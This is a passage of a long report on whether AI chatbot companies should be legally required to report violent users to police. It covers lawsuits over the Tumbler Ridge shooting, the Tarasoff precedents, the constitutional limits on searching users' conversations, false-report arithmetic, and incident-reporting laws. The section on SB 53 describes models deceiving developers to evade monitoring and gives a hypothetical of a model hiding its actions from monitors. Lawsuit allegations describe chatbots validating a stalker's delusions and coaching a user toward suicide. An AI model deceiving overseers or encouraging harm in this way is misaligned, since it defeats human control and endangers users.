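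Lior acknowledges this incentive but expects courts to reject wilful blindness when there is clear evidence of serious harm. That may be optimistic. To penalise a company for not looking, a court would first have to decide that the company should have looked, which would create the broader duty that Lior wants to avoid.

She also warns that moderators aren't clinicians, and even clinicians struggle to predict violence. In *Tarasoff*, the court could compare the therapist's judgment with the standards of a profession. People who review chatbot conversations have no such standards, so a judge would have to decide what a careful reviewer would have done. The company's own referral criteria could serve as evidence, but that would favour companies that set low standards.

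Another difficulty is that many dangerous users, unlike Poddar, don't name a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the local police or parents, because he had threatened no identifiable child. OpenAI could make the same argument unless the logs show that Van Rootselaar named the school or particular people. The plaintiffs could reply that the county would have had to warn a whole neighbourhood about many released offenders, whereas OpenAI needed only to contact the RCMP about one user.

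The woman suing OpenAI over her stalker may have a stronger *Tarasoff* claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that the company knew he was dangerous but failed to warn anyone named in his chats. If she can prove this, OpenAI had an identifiable person to warn. A court could recognise a duty in her case but not in Tumbler Ridge.

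### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 21 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Their lawsuit is one of 41 over the shooting. *B.C. sues OpenAI*, by the consultant Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), reports that the province wants to recover public spending, including the costs of the emergency response, health care and a replacement school. The complaint doesn't give a figure for these costs.

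It makes eight claims, all of which Stacey's family had already made in April. Several of them depend on different facts:

- **Failure to warn the police.** This is the *Tarasoff* claim, and it rests on the allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled their reviewers.
- **Negligent undertaking.** OpenAI allegedly told the public that it detected and referred threats, then did so carelessly.
- **Negligent entrustment.** The company let someone it had banned for violent misuse use ChatGPT again. The usual example is lending a car to a person known to drive drunk.
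- **Aiding and abetting.** The province alleges that OpenAI knowingly gave the attacker substantial assistance.
- **Defective design.** ChatGPT was allegedly built to keep users engaged and to validate them, without reliably refusing dangerous requests.

The claim of negligent undertaking doesn't depend on whether OpenAI resembles a therapist, because a company that volunteers to protect people can be liable for doing it badly. But the province would normally have to show that someone relied on OpenAI or that its carelessness increased the danger. It is hard to argue that the RCMP relied on warnings from a company that didn't know how to contact it. The claim could also discourage openness, because company lawyers will recommend promising less if a published promise to refer dangerous users creates liability.

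The entrustment claim has a different weakness. People who lend a car usually know who is borrowing it, but OpenAI says it didn't know that the attacker had opened a second account. The logs might help the province if they show that OpenAI's systems had linked that account to her.

OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to Canada. On 2 September, before British Columbia filed its complaint, the company argued that the victims, police, mental-health providers and much of the evidence about causation were in the province, beyond the reach of a California subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The individual plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California. Both sides are right about the location of the evidence they rely on, since the evidence about OpenAI's decision is mostly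 in California and the evidence about what the police would have done is in Canada.

Where the case is heard could determine what the families receive. British Columbia's Family Compensation Act sharply limits compensation for the death of a child, according to the lawyer kylaleelawyer in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*. She also points out that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has this kind of duty to warn, so the families would be relying on an untested theory there too.

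On 18 November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases. McIntyre reports that the company denied having any duty to warn the police and argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. The First Amendment argument is most relevant to claims about what ChatGPT wrote. It is much less relevant to OpenAI's failure to call the RCMP, which the province is suing over. A judge could reject every claim about ChatGPT's answers without deciding whether OpenAI should have called the RCMP.

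If the cases stay in California, the court has to decide whether OpenAI had a special relationship with the attacker and whether that relationship required it to act even without a named victim. California judges also consider whether policy reasons justify limiting a duty, such as the burden on the defendant and the effect on the community. The number of users companies might wrongly report would be relevant here.

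At this stage, the judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. If she lets the claims proceed, she will have found only that OpenAI could be liable if they are true. The plaintiffs would still need to prove their allegation that two reviewers recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, and that a referral would probably have prevented the attack. Causation may be the hardest to prove, because the police already knew the attacker and had once removed guns from her home.

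British Columbia faces an additional obstacle because American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services from whoever made them necessary. Parminder Sharma notes that the complaint repeatedly describes the province's costs as "extraordinary, non-recurring", and infers that the province expects this defence. British Columbia passed special laws to help it recover its costs from tobacco and opioid companies, but it has no such law for AI companies and is relying on California's common law. The province could therefore recover nothing even if the families win on the duty to warn.

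Neither the request to move the cases nor the request to dismiss them appears to have been decided by early December 2026.

### Proposals for a new duty

Legislators could create a duty without waiting for a court. New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed a framework for chatbots, which Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises. The title refers to the American numbers for the crisis lifeline and the emergency services. A chatbot provider would have to maintain an escalation policy, disclose it and follow it. The framework separates three kinds of response:

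- Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the police.
- Companies could decide for themselves what to do about content that is worrying but not clearly illegal.
- Users in crisis could be directed to 988 where appropriate.

The framework doesn't require general monitoring, and it holds companies accountable for implementing their policies in good faith. A company that made an honest mistake would be in a better position than one that ignored its own rules, which reduces the pressure to report every doubtful case. The framework also closes a gap in Canada's Bill C-34, which lets a company state that it has no referral criteria.

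But the proposed threshold is harder to meet than the one OpenAI now applies voluntarily, because it requires a specific threat. The proposal might not have required a referral of the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI says didn't meet even its "credible and imminent" test. The framework would be more useful if OpenAI's written policy had required a referral and managers had overruled it, because an investigator could then identify a breach.

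British Columbia has asked Ottawa for two changes. In a statement from the B.C. government (2026), Attorney General Niki Sharma called for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for credible risks. Those standards could become a duty to report, depending on how Parliament wrote them. By the time she announced the lawsuit, Sharma had also proposed amending the Criminal Code "to ensure a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions". *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported on the request that week.

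The Criminal Code proposal seems aimed mainly at what a chatbot does, such as helping someone plan an attack, and wouldn't necessarily punish an executive who decided not to call the police. Canadian criminal negligence can cover a failure to act, but only when the person had a legal duty to act. Prosecutors couldn't easily use that offence against such an executive unless Parliament created a duty to report or a court recognised one.

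The threat of prison would also give executives a strong reason to refer doubtful cases. A fine on the company for ignoring its own policy would give them less reason to do so.

Some lawyers think British Columbia should legislate on its own. Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of the province, said he would have made it mandatory to report such threats to the police. The lawyer kylaleelawyer argues that the province could pass such a law in a single session, years before its lawsuit ends. British Columbia already requires hospitals to report gunshot wounds to the police. Unlike those hospitals, though, OpenAI's reviewers are mostly outside the province, in California, so British Columbia might win a fine in its own courts and then struggle to collect it. A province also can't create criminal offences, which only Parliament can do.

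In 2015, the US Senate Intelligence Committee approved a similar duty, which would have required internet companies to report terrorist activity they knew about. Senator Ron Wyden blocked the provision, arguing that companies would avoid looking for terrorist content if finding it created a legal risk, and it never became law. His objection applies equally to Lior's duty and to any law that covers only what a company already knows.

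### The constitutional problem with a duty to search

A legislature could remove that incentive by requiring companies to search for dangerous users. In the United States, this would raise a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't normally restrict a private company searching its own records. If the government makes the company search, however, a court may treat the company as an agent of the state. Its searches could then need a warrant, and a judge could exclude from trial any conversations found without one.

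American courts have applied this distinction between reporting and searching to child sexual abuse material. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California decided that Yahoo and Facebook were not government agents when they searched a user's accounts. Federal law required them to report what they found, but it didn't require them to look. Lior's duty and the NYU framework also require reporting but not searching, which gives them some protection against a constitutional challenge.

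The government can also go too far without issuing an order. In 1989, the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test employees for drugs and alcohol in some cases and allowed them to in others. The court treated even the optional tests as government action, partly because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests done and the results shared. If an official guideline strongly encouraged chatbot companies to scan conversations and send the results to the police, courts could treat those scans as government action too.

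Whether users have Fourth Amendment rights in their chats is also unsettled. Under an older doctrine, people lose much of their protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Panellists at a 2026 privacy conference argued that this doctrine shouldn't apply to chatbot conversations, but Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes the question as open. Best Lawyers says the reasoning in *Chatrie*, a Supreme Court case about location data held by Google, supports the panellists, but acknowledges that the ruling doesn't cover chats. If users have no such rights, the state-agent problem largely disappears in the United States.

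Human review can affect whether police need a warrant, as well as how accurate a report is. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee opened them before the company reported him. The federal appeals court that covers California held that an investigator needed a warrant to look at them. Other federal appeals courts have ruled differently on similar searches. If *Wilson*'s reasoning extends to chats, police in California who receive an automated report may need a warrant before reading a conversation that no employee has read.

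These rules are less of an obstacle in an emergency. Police can usually act without a warrant when someone's life is in immediate danger, and their visit can still prevent a shooting even if a court later excludes the evidence. The greatest risk is to prosecutions that begin with routine scanning, where the danger was less urgent and the police had time to seek a warrant.

A similar problem arises in Canada under section 8 of the Charter. To decide whether a private party acted for the state, Canadian courts ask whether it would have done the same without the state's involvement. OpenAI could argue that it would have, because it was scanning and reviewing conversations before governments took an interest. A company that began scanning only because Parliament required it would have a much weaker argument.

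The police may face restrictions on searching what a company gives them, even if the company was not acting for the state. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a school board lawfully examined a teacher's work laptop, then gave the laptop and copies of its contents to the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the police still needed a warrant to search the laptop, but allowed the evidence at trial. By the same reasoning, the RCMP might need a warrant to search a chat history that OpenAI had volunteered, at least outside an emergency.

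This could complicate any reporting duty that Canada adds to Bill C-34. Section 51 would already require a chatbot to recognise when a user intends to kill someone. If Parliament also required the company to report those users, the law would compel it both to detect them and to disclose information about them to the police. Parliament could reduce the risk by limiting the duty to emergencies, or requiring the company to send only a short warning until the police obtain a warrant for the rest of the conversation.

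## Would more reports to the police prevent violence?

A duty to report dangerous users would have to prevent enough violence to justify its harm to people who would never have hurt anyone. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for chatbots. The closest evidence comes from older reporting duties for therapists and internet companies, and from a few cases in which a chatbot user killed people or died. Arithmetic also shows that a company with accurate detection could still report many harmless people.

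### How accurate detection still produces false reports

As an illustration, suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 1,000 of whom plan serious violence in a given year. If the company's software flags 90% of those 1,000 and 0.1% of everyone else, it will correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag about a million.

Employees then review every flagged account and report 90% of the dangerous users among them and 1% of the harmless ones. The police receive reports on 810 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one report in 13 concerns a real danger. Most reports are wrong, even though the software clears 99.9% of harmless users and the reviewers clear 99% of those it flags, because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one. The police never hear about the other 190 dangerous users, because the software misses 100 of them and the reviewers clear 90.

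The company can make its software more or less sensitive. The table adds two invented settings and assumes that the reviewers stay equally accurate.

| Setting | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Correct reports to police | Mistaken reports to police | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.01% | 630 | 1,000 | 370 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 810 | 10,000 | 190 |
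| Loose | 95% | 1% | 855 | 100,000 | 145 |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one finds 180 more dangerous users, and the company reports 50 more harmless people for each of them. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one finds only 45 more, and the company reports 2,000 more harmless people for each. The number of flags to review would also rise from one million to ten million. At five minutes per account, reviewing them in a year would take about 460 full-time reviewers instead of 46. If the company didn't hire them, its reviewers would have to rush and would probably make more mistakes.

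The share of reports that are correct depends heavily on how many users are really planning violence, which nobody knows. If there were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the middle setting would produce 8,100 correct reports alongside the same 10,000 mistaken ones. Rijo reports that OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would report about 800 people a year, half as many as under the strict setting, so its real threshold may be higher than any in the table.

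Reporting may be worthwhile even if its hit rate is low. Many people would accept 12 unnecessary police inquiries to find one person planning a massacre, if officers handled them gently. Fewer would accept 117, the ratio under the loose setting. Even after a report identifies a dangerous person, the police can stop him only if they work out where he is, recognise the danger, and have the time and legal power to act.

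### Did duties to warn reduce homicide?

After the *Tarasoff* ruling on therapists in 1976, American states adopted their own versions in different years, and some never did. This let the economist Griffin Edwards compare what happened to homicide in states with and without a duty to warn. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, used data from 1981 to 2003 and distinguished mandatory duties, under which a therapist must warn, from discretionary ones, under which a therapist may. In simplified form, his model was:

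log of homicide rate = a × (mandatory duty) + b × (discretionary duty) + controls + state effect + year effect

The state effect accounts for permanent differences between, say, Texas and Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national changes. The controls include unemployment, police spending, beer taxes and cocaine use. After these adjustments, *a* is the average change in a state's homicide rate once the state had a mandatory duty.

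Edwards found that mandatory duties increased homicide by about 5%. The published version of his paper, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), puts the increase at 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people. Discretionary duties had no statistically significant effect.

Edwards estimated a larger effect when he excluded killings by strangers, which makes sense because a therapist can usually warn only a victim the patient has identified. The laws had almost no relationship with manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, so the estimate probably doesn't just reflect a general rise in crime. Homicide also didn't rise in the two years before a law took effect.

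His explanation is that mandatory duties kept dangerous people from getting treatment. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts or avoided therapy, and therapists may have turned away the riskiest patients. He did not test whether any of these happened.

There are good reasons to doubt the result:

- **The effect is very large.** Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental-health services commit about 10% of homicides in Britain. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to increase all homicides by 5%. He replies that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people who avoided therapy on account of the law.
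- **Many states passed their laws during the crack epidemic.** Edwards had no consistent measure of crack use and combined drug deaths in earlier years with federal cocaine arrests in later ones. If crack spread fastest in states that had just adopted a mandatory duty, the model could blame the duty for drug killings.
- **The estimate has changed.** An early draft from January 2010 put the increase at about 9%, according to Behar (2010), in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*. Revisions are normal, but an estimate that falls by almost half may depend heavily on the choice of model.
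- **The method has a known weakness.** Economists have since found that models of this kind can mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effect grows or fades over time.

Edwards's estimate for discretionary duties was too imprecise to show whether they helped, had no effect or did some harm. His study therefore doesn't establish that letting companies choose whether to report is safer than requiring them to.

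It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to chatbots. Therapy can make a violent patient less dangerous, so driving him out of it can make violence more likely. A violent user who stops confiding in ChatGPT may lose some support, or he may lose encouragement to be violent. The study is a reason to look for unintended effects before imposing a duty, but it doesn't show how large they would be.

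Courts rarely held therapists liable for failing to warn. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counted 70 appellate cases between 1985 and 2006, only six of which ended in a verdict for the plaintiff. If the duty changed how therapists behaved, fear of a lawsuit probably mattered more than the risk of losing one. The same fear would probably affect AI companies, which might report too many people even if judges applied the law leniently.

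### What happened when internet companies had to report

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) passes companies' mandatory reports of child abuse material to the police through its CyberTipline. These tips lead to the rescue of children and the arrest of abusers, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. The CyberTipline shows that company reports can protect people but are hard to use in large numbers.

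NCMEC's *Briefly* classed half of all reports in 2023, about 18 million, as "informational", a category that includes reports lacking the detail police need. The share fell to 22% in 2024, but only partly because the reports improved.

The Stanford researchers interviewed 66 people at technology companies, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. They wrote in Lawfare that officers described wasting time on tips that turned out to be unimportant and overlooking others that could have revealed a child being abused. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report* describes two similar tips that contain nothing to show an officer which to investigate first. Ortutay and O’Brien write in *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* that the number of tips also overwhelms the police, but the researchers thought the core problems went beyond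 volume.

Reports can increase even if users behave no worse. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that CyberTipline reports had grown steadily over a decade, mostly because social media companies had more accounts. The paper rejects claims of an "explosion" of abuse material but still describes NCMEC as close to breaking point. If companies had a duty to report violence, those reports could also increase as more people use chatbots.

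OpenAI alone sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, roughly 300 times its rate of violence referrals. A duty to report violence wouldn't necessarily produce as many reports, because software can automatically match known abuse images but can't identify murder plans that way. But violence reports are also harder to sort, because an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas an officer who reads a violent conversation has to predict whether the user will commit one.

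Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broader reporting duty, which covers threats to life and safety. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 1,789 reports under it between October 2023 and the end of 2024, according to the German government's report to parliament, *Bericht über die Art und Anzahl der dem Bundeskriminalamt gemeldeten Straftaten*. This total excludes tips sent through NCMEC.

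Three German companies (the chat services Knuddels and Deutscher Chat, and the web host Hetzner) sent 87% of the reports. The largest platforms and search engines, each with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, sent only 95. The government suspects that they aren't fully complying, partly because Article 18 doesn't list the crimes it covers. It also found no change in how companies reported child abuse through NCMEC after the article took effect. A legal duty doesn't guarantee more reports, at least when its wording is vague.

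Most of the reports had little to do with the kind of violence in Tumbler Ridge. The BKA assigned 1,055 to sexual offences and only seven to crimes against life. Another 62 concerned crimes against personal freedom, a category that includes threats, so seven is too low a count of the times companies reported someone who might kill.

About 71% of the 2024 reports were relevant to the police, compared with one in 13 in the illustrative example. But the BKA counted a report as relevant if it involved a crime or a risk of suicide, even if the person was unlikely to attack anyone. It could identify the responsible local authority in only 64% of cases that year, largely because many reports were incomplete or badly structured. The government calls the high share of relevant reports proof that the rule matters, but it gives no count of arrests or prevented attacks.

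A separate BKA office for online hate and extremism opened in February 2022 under an earlier German law on social networks, according to the Bundesregierung's *Transparenz, Kontrolle und Neutralität der externen Meldestrukturen* (2025). This office also receives few reports from companies. In the second quarter of 2025, "trusted flaggers" such as hotlines and media regulators submitted 6,073 of its 6,241 reports, according to heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"* (2025).

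### Would a report have changed the outcome?

The Tumbler Ridge attacker, Van Rootselaar, was already known to the police. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, makes this the centre of his argument against a duty to report in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. He points out that doctors had hospitalised her involuntarily more than once, and that police had seized guns from the home but the lawful owner, another person, petitioned to get them back. The professionals closest to her knew far more than OpenAI, which knew only what she had typed.

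Diab accepts that Canadian law requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. He thinks AI companies differ because they would have to predict what someone will do from fragments of language. Professional threat assessors also consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, and even they struggle to make such predictions. He expects that a legal duty to report would lead companies to send police large numbers of ambiguous reports, and would prefer governments to develop voluntary standards with the companies, the police and health professionals.

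The same facts also support the view that a report could have helped. If the police had read the chats alongside her history, they might have judged her more dangerous than either they or OpenAI did alone. A report can also prompt a new assessment of a person whose file has no recent entries. Officers could have interviewed her again, contacted her doctors or asked how the owner was storing the guns.

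Even so, the attack came eight months after the ban. That gave the police plenty of time to act, but the effect of a single visit in June could have worn off by February. To prevent the attack, a report would have needed to lead to lasting treatment, supervision or the removal of the guns. If the police returned the guns before June 2025, a report might have justified taking them away again. If they returned them later, the report might have given a court a reason to refuse the owner's petition.

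Research on American "red flag" laws, which let a court temporarily take guns from someone who appears dangerous, gives some idea of what removing guns can achieve. *Racial and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws*, a review of earlier research, describes one study in which suicide rates fell by 4% among white people and 13% among other groups after states adopted these laws. The study found no significant effect on homicide. The review raises serious concerns about bias, because the study left out cases where a state recorded fewer than ten deaths in a year. If the pattern is real, warning the police may do more to prevent suicide than homicide. But OpenAI said in 2025 that it didn't refer suicidal users to the police.

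Companies also have more information than Diab's word "fragments" suggests. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told the New York Times that a chatbot conversation can be easier to assess than a cryptic web search because it contains much more, according to The Star. Marple wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do. But Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that police can't do much with reports that aren't "timely, relevant and actionable".

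An independent body could sort the reports before they reached the police. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to FINTRAC, a federal agency that decides what to pass on. Diab thinks such a body would reduce over-reporting but would still have to work from the same fragments. It would have more information if the law let it check police and medical records. It could then combine those records with the AI companies' information, which nobody did in Tumbler Ridge. It could also track what happened to the people it cleared and learn which warning signs matter. But it would hold extremely sensitive files on many people who had done nothing wrong.

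A duty to report wouldn't have helped in Las Vegas, because OpenAI didn't know about Matthew Livelsberger until after he had blown up a Cybertruck there. He killed only himself, but seven bystanders were injured. Better detection might have helped, since he had asked about explosives, where to get supplies on his route from Colorado to Nevada, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. Even then, the police would have had only five days to find a soldier who had probably done nothing illegal yet.

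A report to the police might have come too late to prevent the Florida State University shooting, in which two people died. Lior writes that Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, allegedly discussed with ChatGPT how to use his weapon most effectively and, only hours before the attack, asked how the country might react to a shooting. If that question was the first message alarming enough to report, the software, a reviewer, a police dispatcher and officers on campus would all have had to act within those hours. Police might not have read one report among thousands in time. Reporting his earlier messages may have offered a better chance of preventing the attack, but it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's systems flagged any of them.

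Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide in Florida in October 2025. According to his father's lawsuit, he had developed a romantic attachment to Google's chatbot Gemini, which coached him to leave his body behind. If Google flagged his account 38 times, as the suit says, it had many chances to intervene, most of which didn't require the police. An employee could have read the conversations, closed the account or tried to get him help. If Google had forwarded every flag, the police would have received 38 reports about one man without knowing which one mattered.

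| Case | What the company knew beforehand | What might have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Software had flagged the account and employees had reviewed it | A report that led police to reassess her and her access to guns |
| Las Vegas | Apparently nothing; OpenAI found the chats afterwards | Better detection of a series of questions |
| Florida State University | Not publicly known | Earlier detection and a very fast response |
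| Gavalas | 38 flags, according to the lawsuit | Human review and an end to the conversations |

A new duty to report would most plausibly have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge, because that is the only one of the four cases in which employees are known to have read the conversations and decided not to refer them to the police. Even there, a report would have helped only if the police had done something they had not already tried.

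The decisions in these cases also look easier than they were, because everyone now knows that somebody died. When a report leads to an arrest, it's hard to tell whether it prevented violence. OpenAI's report about the Florida man who threatened his ex-girlfriend may well have saved her life, but his arrest can't prove that he would have carried out the threat.

### The harm that reports can do

If people think a chatbot may report them, some may stop telling it about their violent thoughts. There is some evidence of this in therapy. Edwards cites one survey in which 25% of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence after *Tarasoff*, and another in which 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. He warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because they disliked a rule that exposed them to lawsuits. The surveys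 also recorded what therapists believed about their patients, and the patients might have answered differently.

For chatbots, this chilling effect is still conjecture. Diab plausibly predicts that people who use chatbots to work through difficult emotions will change what they say or stop using them this way. The total number of users wouldn't reveal this, because someone can keep using ChatGPT for work and never again mention wanting to hurt his brother. OpenAI could look for the effect by counting how often users raise such subjects before and after a widely reported arrest.

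Some of those conversations are worth protecting even if they don't involve treatment. OpenAI notes that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. A frightened person who doesn't ask how to leave a violent partner could lose a lot, far more than a novelist who avoids a murder scene.

Police encounters are a more immediate danger. The forced hospitalisation in Strasbourg and the Brazilian suspect's weeks in custody show that a report can have serious consequences without a conviction. American police have killed people during mental-health crises, though the risk after a chatbot referral is unknown. In the example's middle setting, a one-in-10,000 chance of police killing a harmless person would mean about one death a year. Correct reports could easily prevent more deaths than that, but only if police responded effectively.

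Therapists' experience suggests that a duty can also make professionals quicker to use force. Edwards cites survey evidence that psychologists became 30% more likely to commit patients to hospital involuntarily after *Tarasoff*. The figure doesn't show how many of those commitments were mistakes, since some of the patients may have been dangerous. Sending a clinician with armed officers, or instead of them, might reduce the harm from a mistaken report.

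Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *Germany right wing internet posts targeted almost 100 times more often* (Brussels Signal, 2025) gives figures that the right-wing party AfD obtained from the German government. Of the criminally relevant cases that agencies sent to the BKA's hate and extremism office in the second quarter of 2025, about 45% involved insults to or defamation of politicians, and agencies reported right-wing posts almost 100 times more often than left-wing ones. The AfD has an interest in showing bias, and the skew isn't necessarily an error, since right-wing users may have posted more illegal material or the hotlines may have searched for it more. The figures do show that an office can spend much of its time on speech that has little to do with killing.

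The idea that chatbot referrals would be wrong more often for some groups than others is also conjecture. Software might misread slang or languages with little training data, and reviewers might find the same fantasy more alarming if the user has a Muslim name or mentions schizophrenia. People with psychosis could be especially likely to be reported by mistake, because a delusion may sound like a plan. A company could test its reviewers by giving them conversations that differ only in the user's name, dialect or diagnosis and comparing how often they recommend calling the police.

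## When must a developer report its own system's failures to a regulator?

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU can require AI companies to report incidents involving their own systems to a regulator, separately from any referral to the police. The three American laws cover few incidents less serious than a disaster, so a company could obey all of them without telling a regulator that a user it had flagged went on to kill people. EU law can cover a single death, but part of it doesn't take effect until December 2027.

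### What the American laws count as an incident

The American rules grew out of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report on frontier AI recommended incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 was an attempt to put those recommendations into law, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The experts drew on "adverse event" reporting in fields such as medicine, where manufacturers and doctors report harm that appears after a drug goes on sale. The same reasoning applies to AI because developers can't test a model for every use before they release it.

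SB 53 is much narrower than a drug-safety system. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, which are those that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or have started to. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or changes or copies them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
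- **Catastrophe.** A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harm that chatbots have allegedly caused so far. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

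- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same four clauses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that New York's earlier version instead tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The deception clause is the only one of the four that can require a report before any harm occurs.

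New York could widen its rules most easily, because its new AI office may, without waiting for the legislature, consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology must review every year the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers, but it doesn't have to review what counts as an incident.

### Deadlines and penalties in the three states

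California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

Suppose an engineer finds logs on a Monday that strongly suggest a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitors, and the company spends two weeks confirming it. If the logs support a reasonable belief that this was a critical safety incident, New York and Illinois would require a report by that Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it finished its investigation, and so had another 15 days to report it. A quick report will contain more mistakes, but all three laws let developers amend it later.

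The initial report can be short. Each state's form must include the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The laws don't require the developer to explain the cause.

All three states set a faster deadline if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. The developer must then inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This resembles a duty to report dangerous users, but a user's threat alone doesn't trigger it, because the event must already meet one of the four definitions.

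The fines for failing to report are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, can be fined, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of their revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no such fine. A large company may worry more about embarrassment than the fine, but a confidential report can't embarrass it publicly unless the state sues or someone leaks the report.

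### The EU's two reporting duties

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include some of those used in hiring, education, border control and policing. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes:

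- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadline depends on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues list two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else.

The EU has postponed the duty to report failures of high-risk AI systems. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates. Providers must report incidents from 2 December 2027 if their systems are high-risk because of how people use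 them, as in hiring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duty starts on 2 August 2028.

The amended *Article 113* postpones the duty indirectly. It delays the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in a different chapter, but a duty on providers of high-risk systems has little effect until the classification rules apply. The guidance meant to explain the duty to providers is also unfinished. A draft accompanied the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and Latvijas Banka still describes the guidance as a draft.

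Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, is more relevant to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

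A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. Companies have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that hasn't signed the code must still comply with Article 55, but it can propose another way to do so.

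| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
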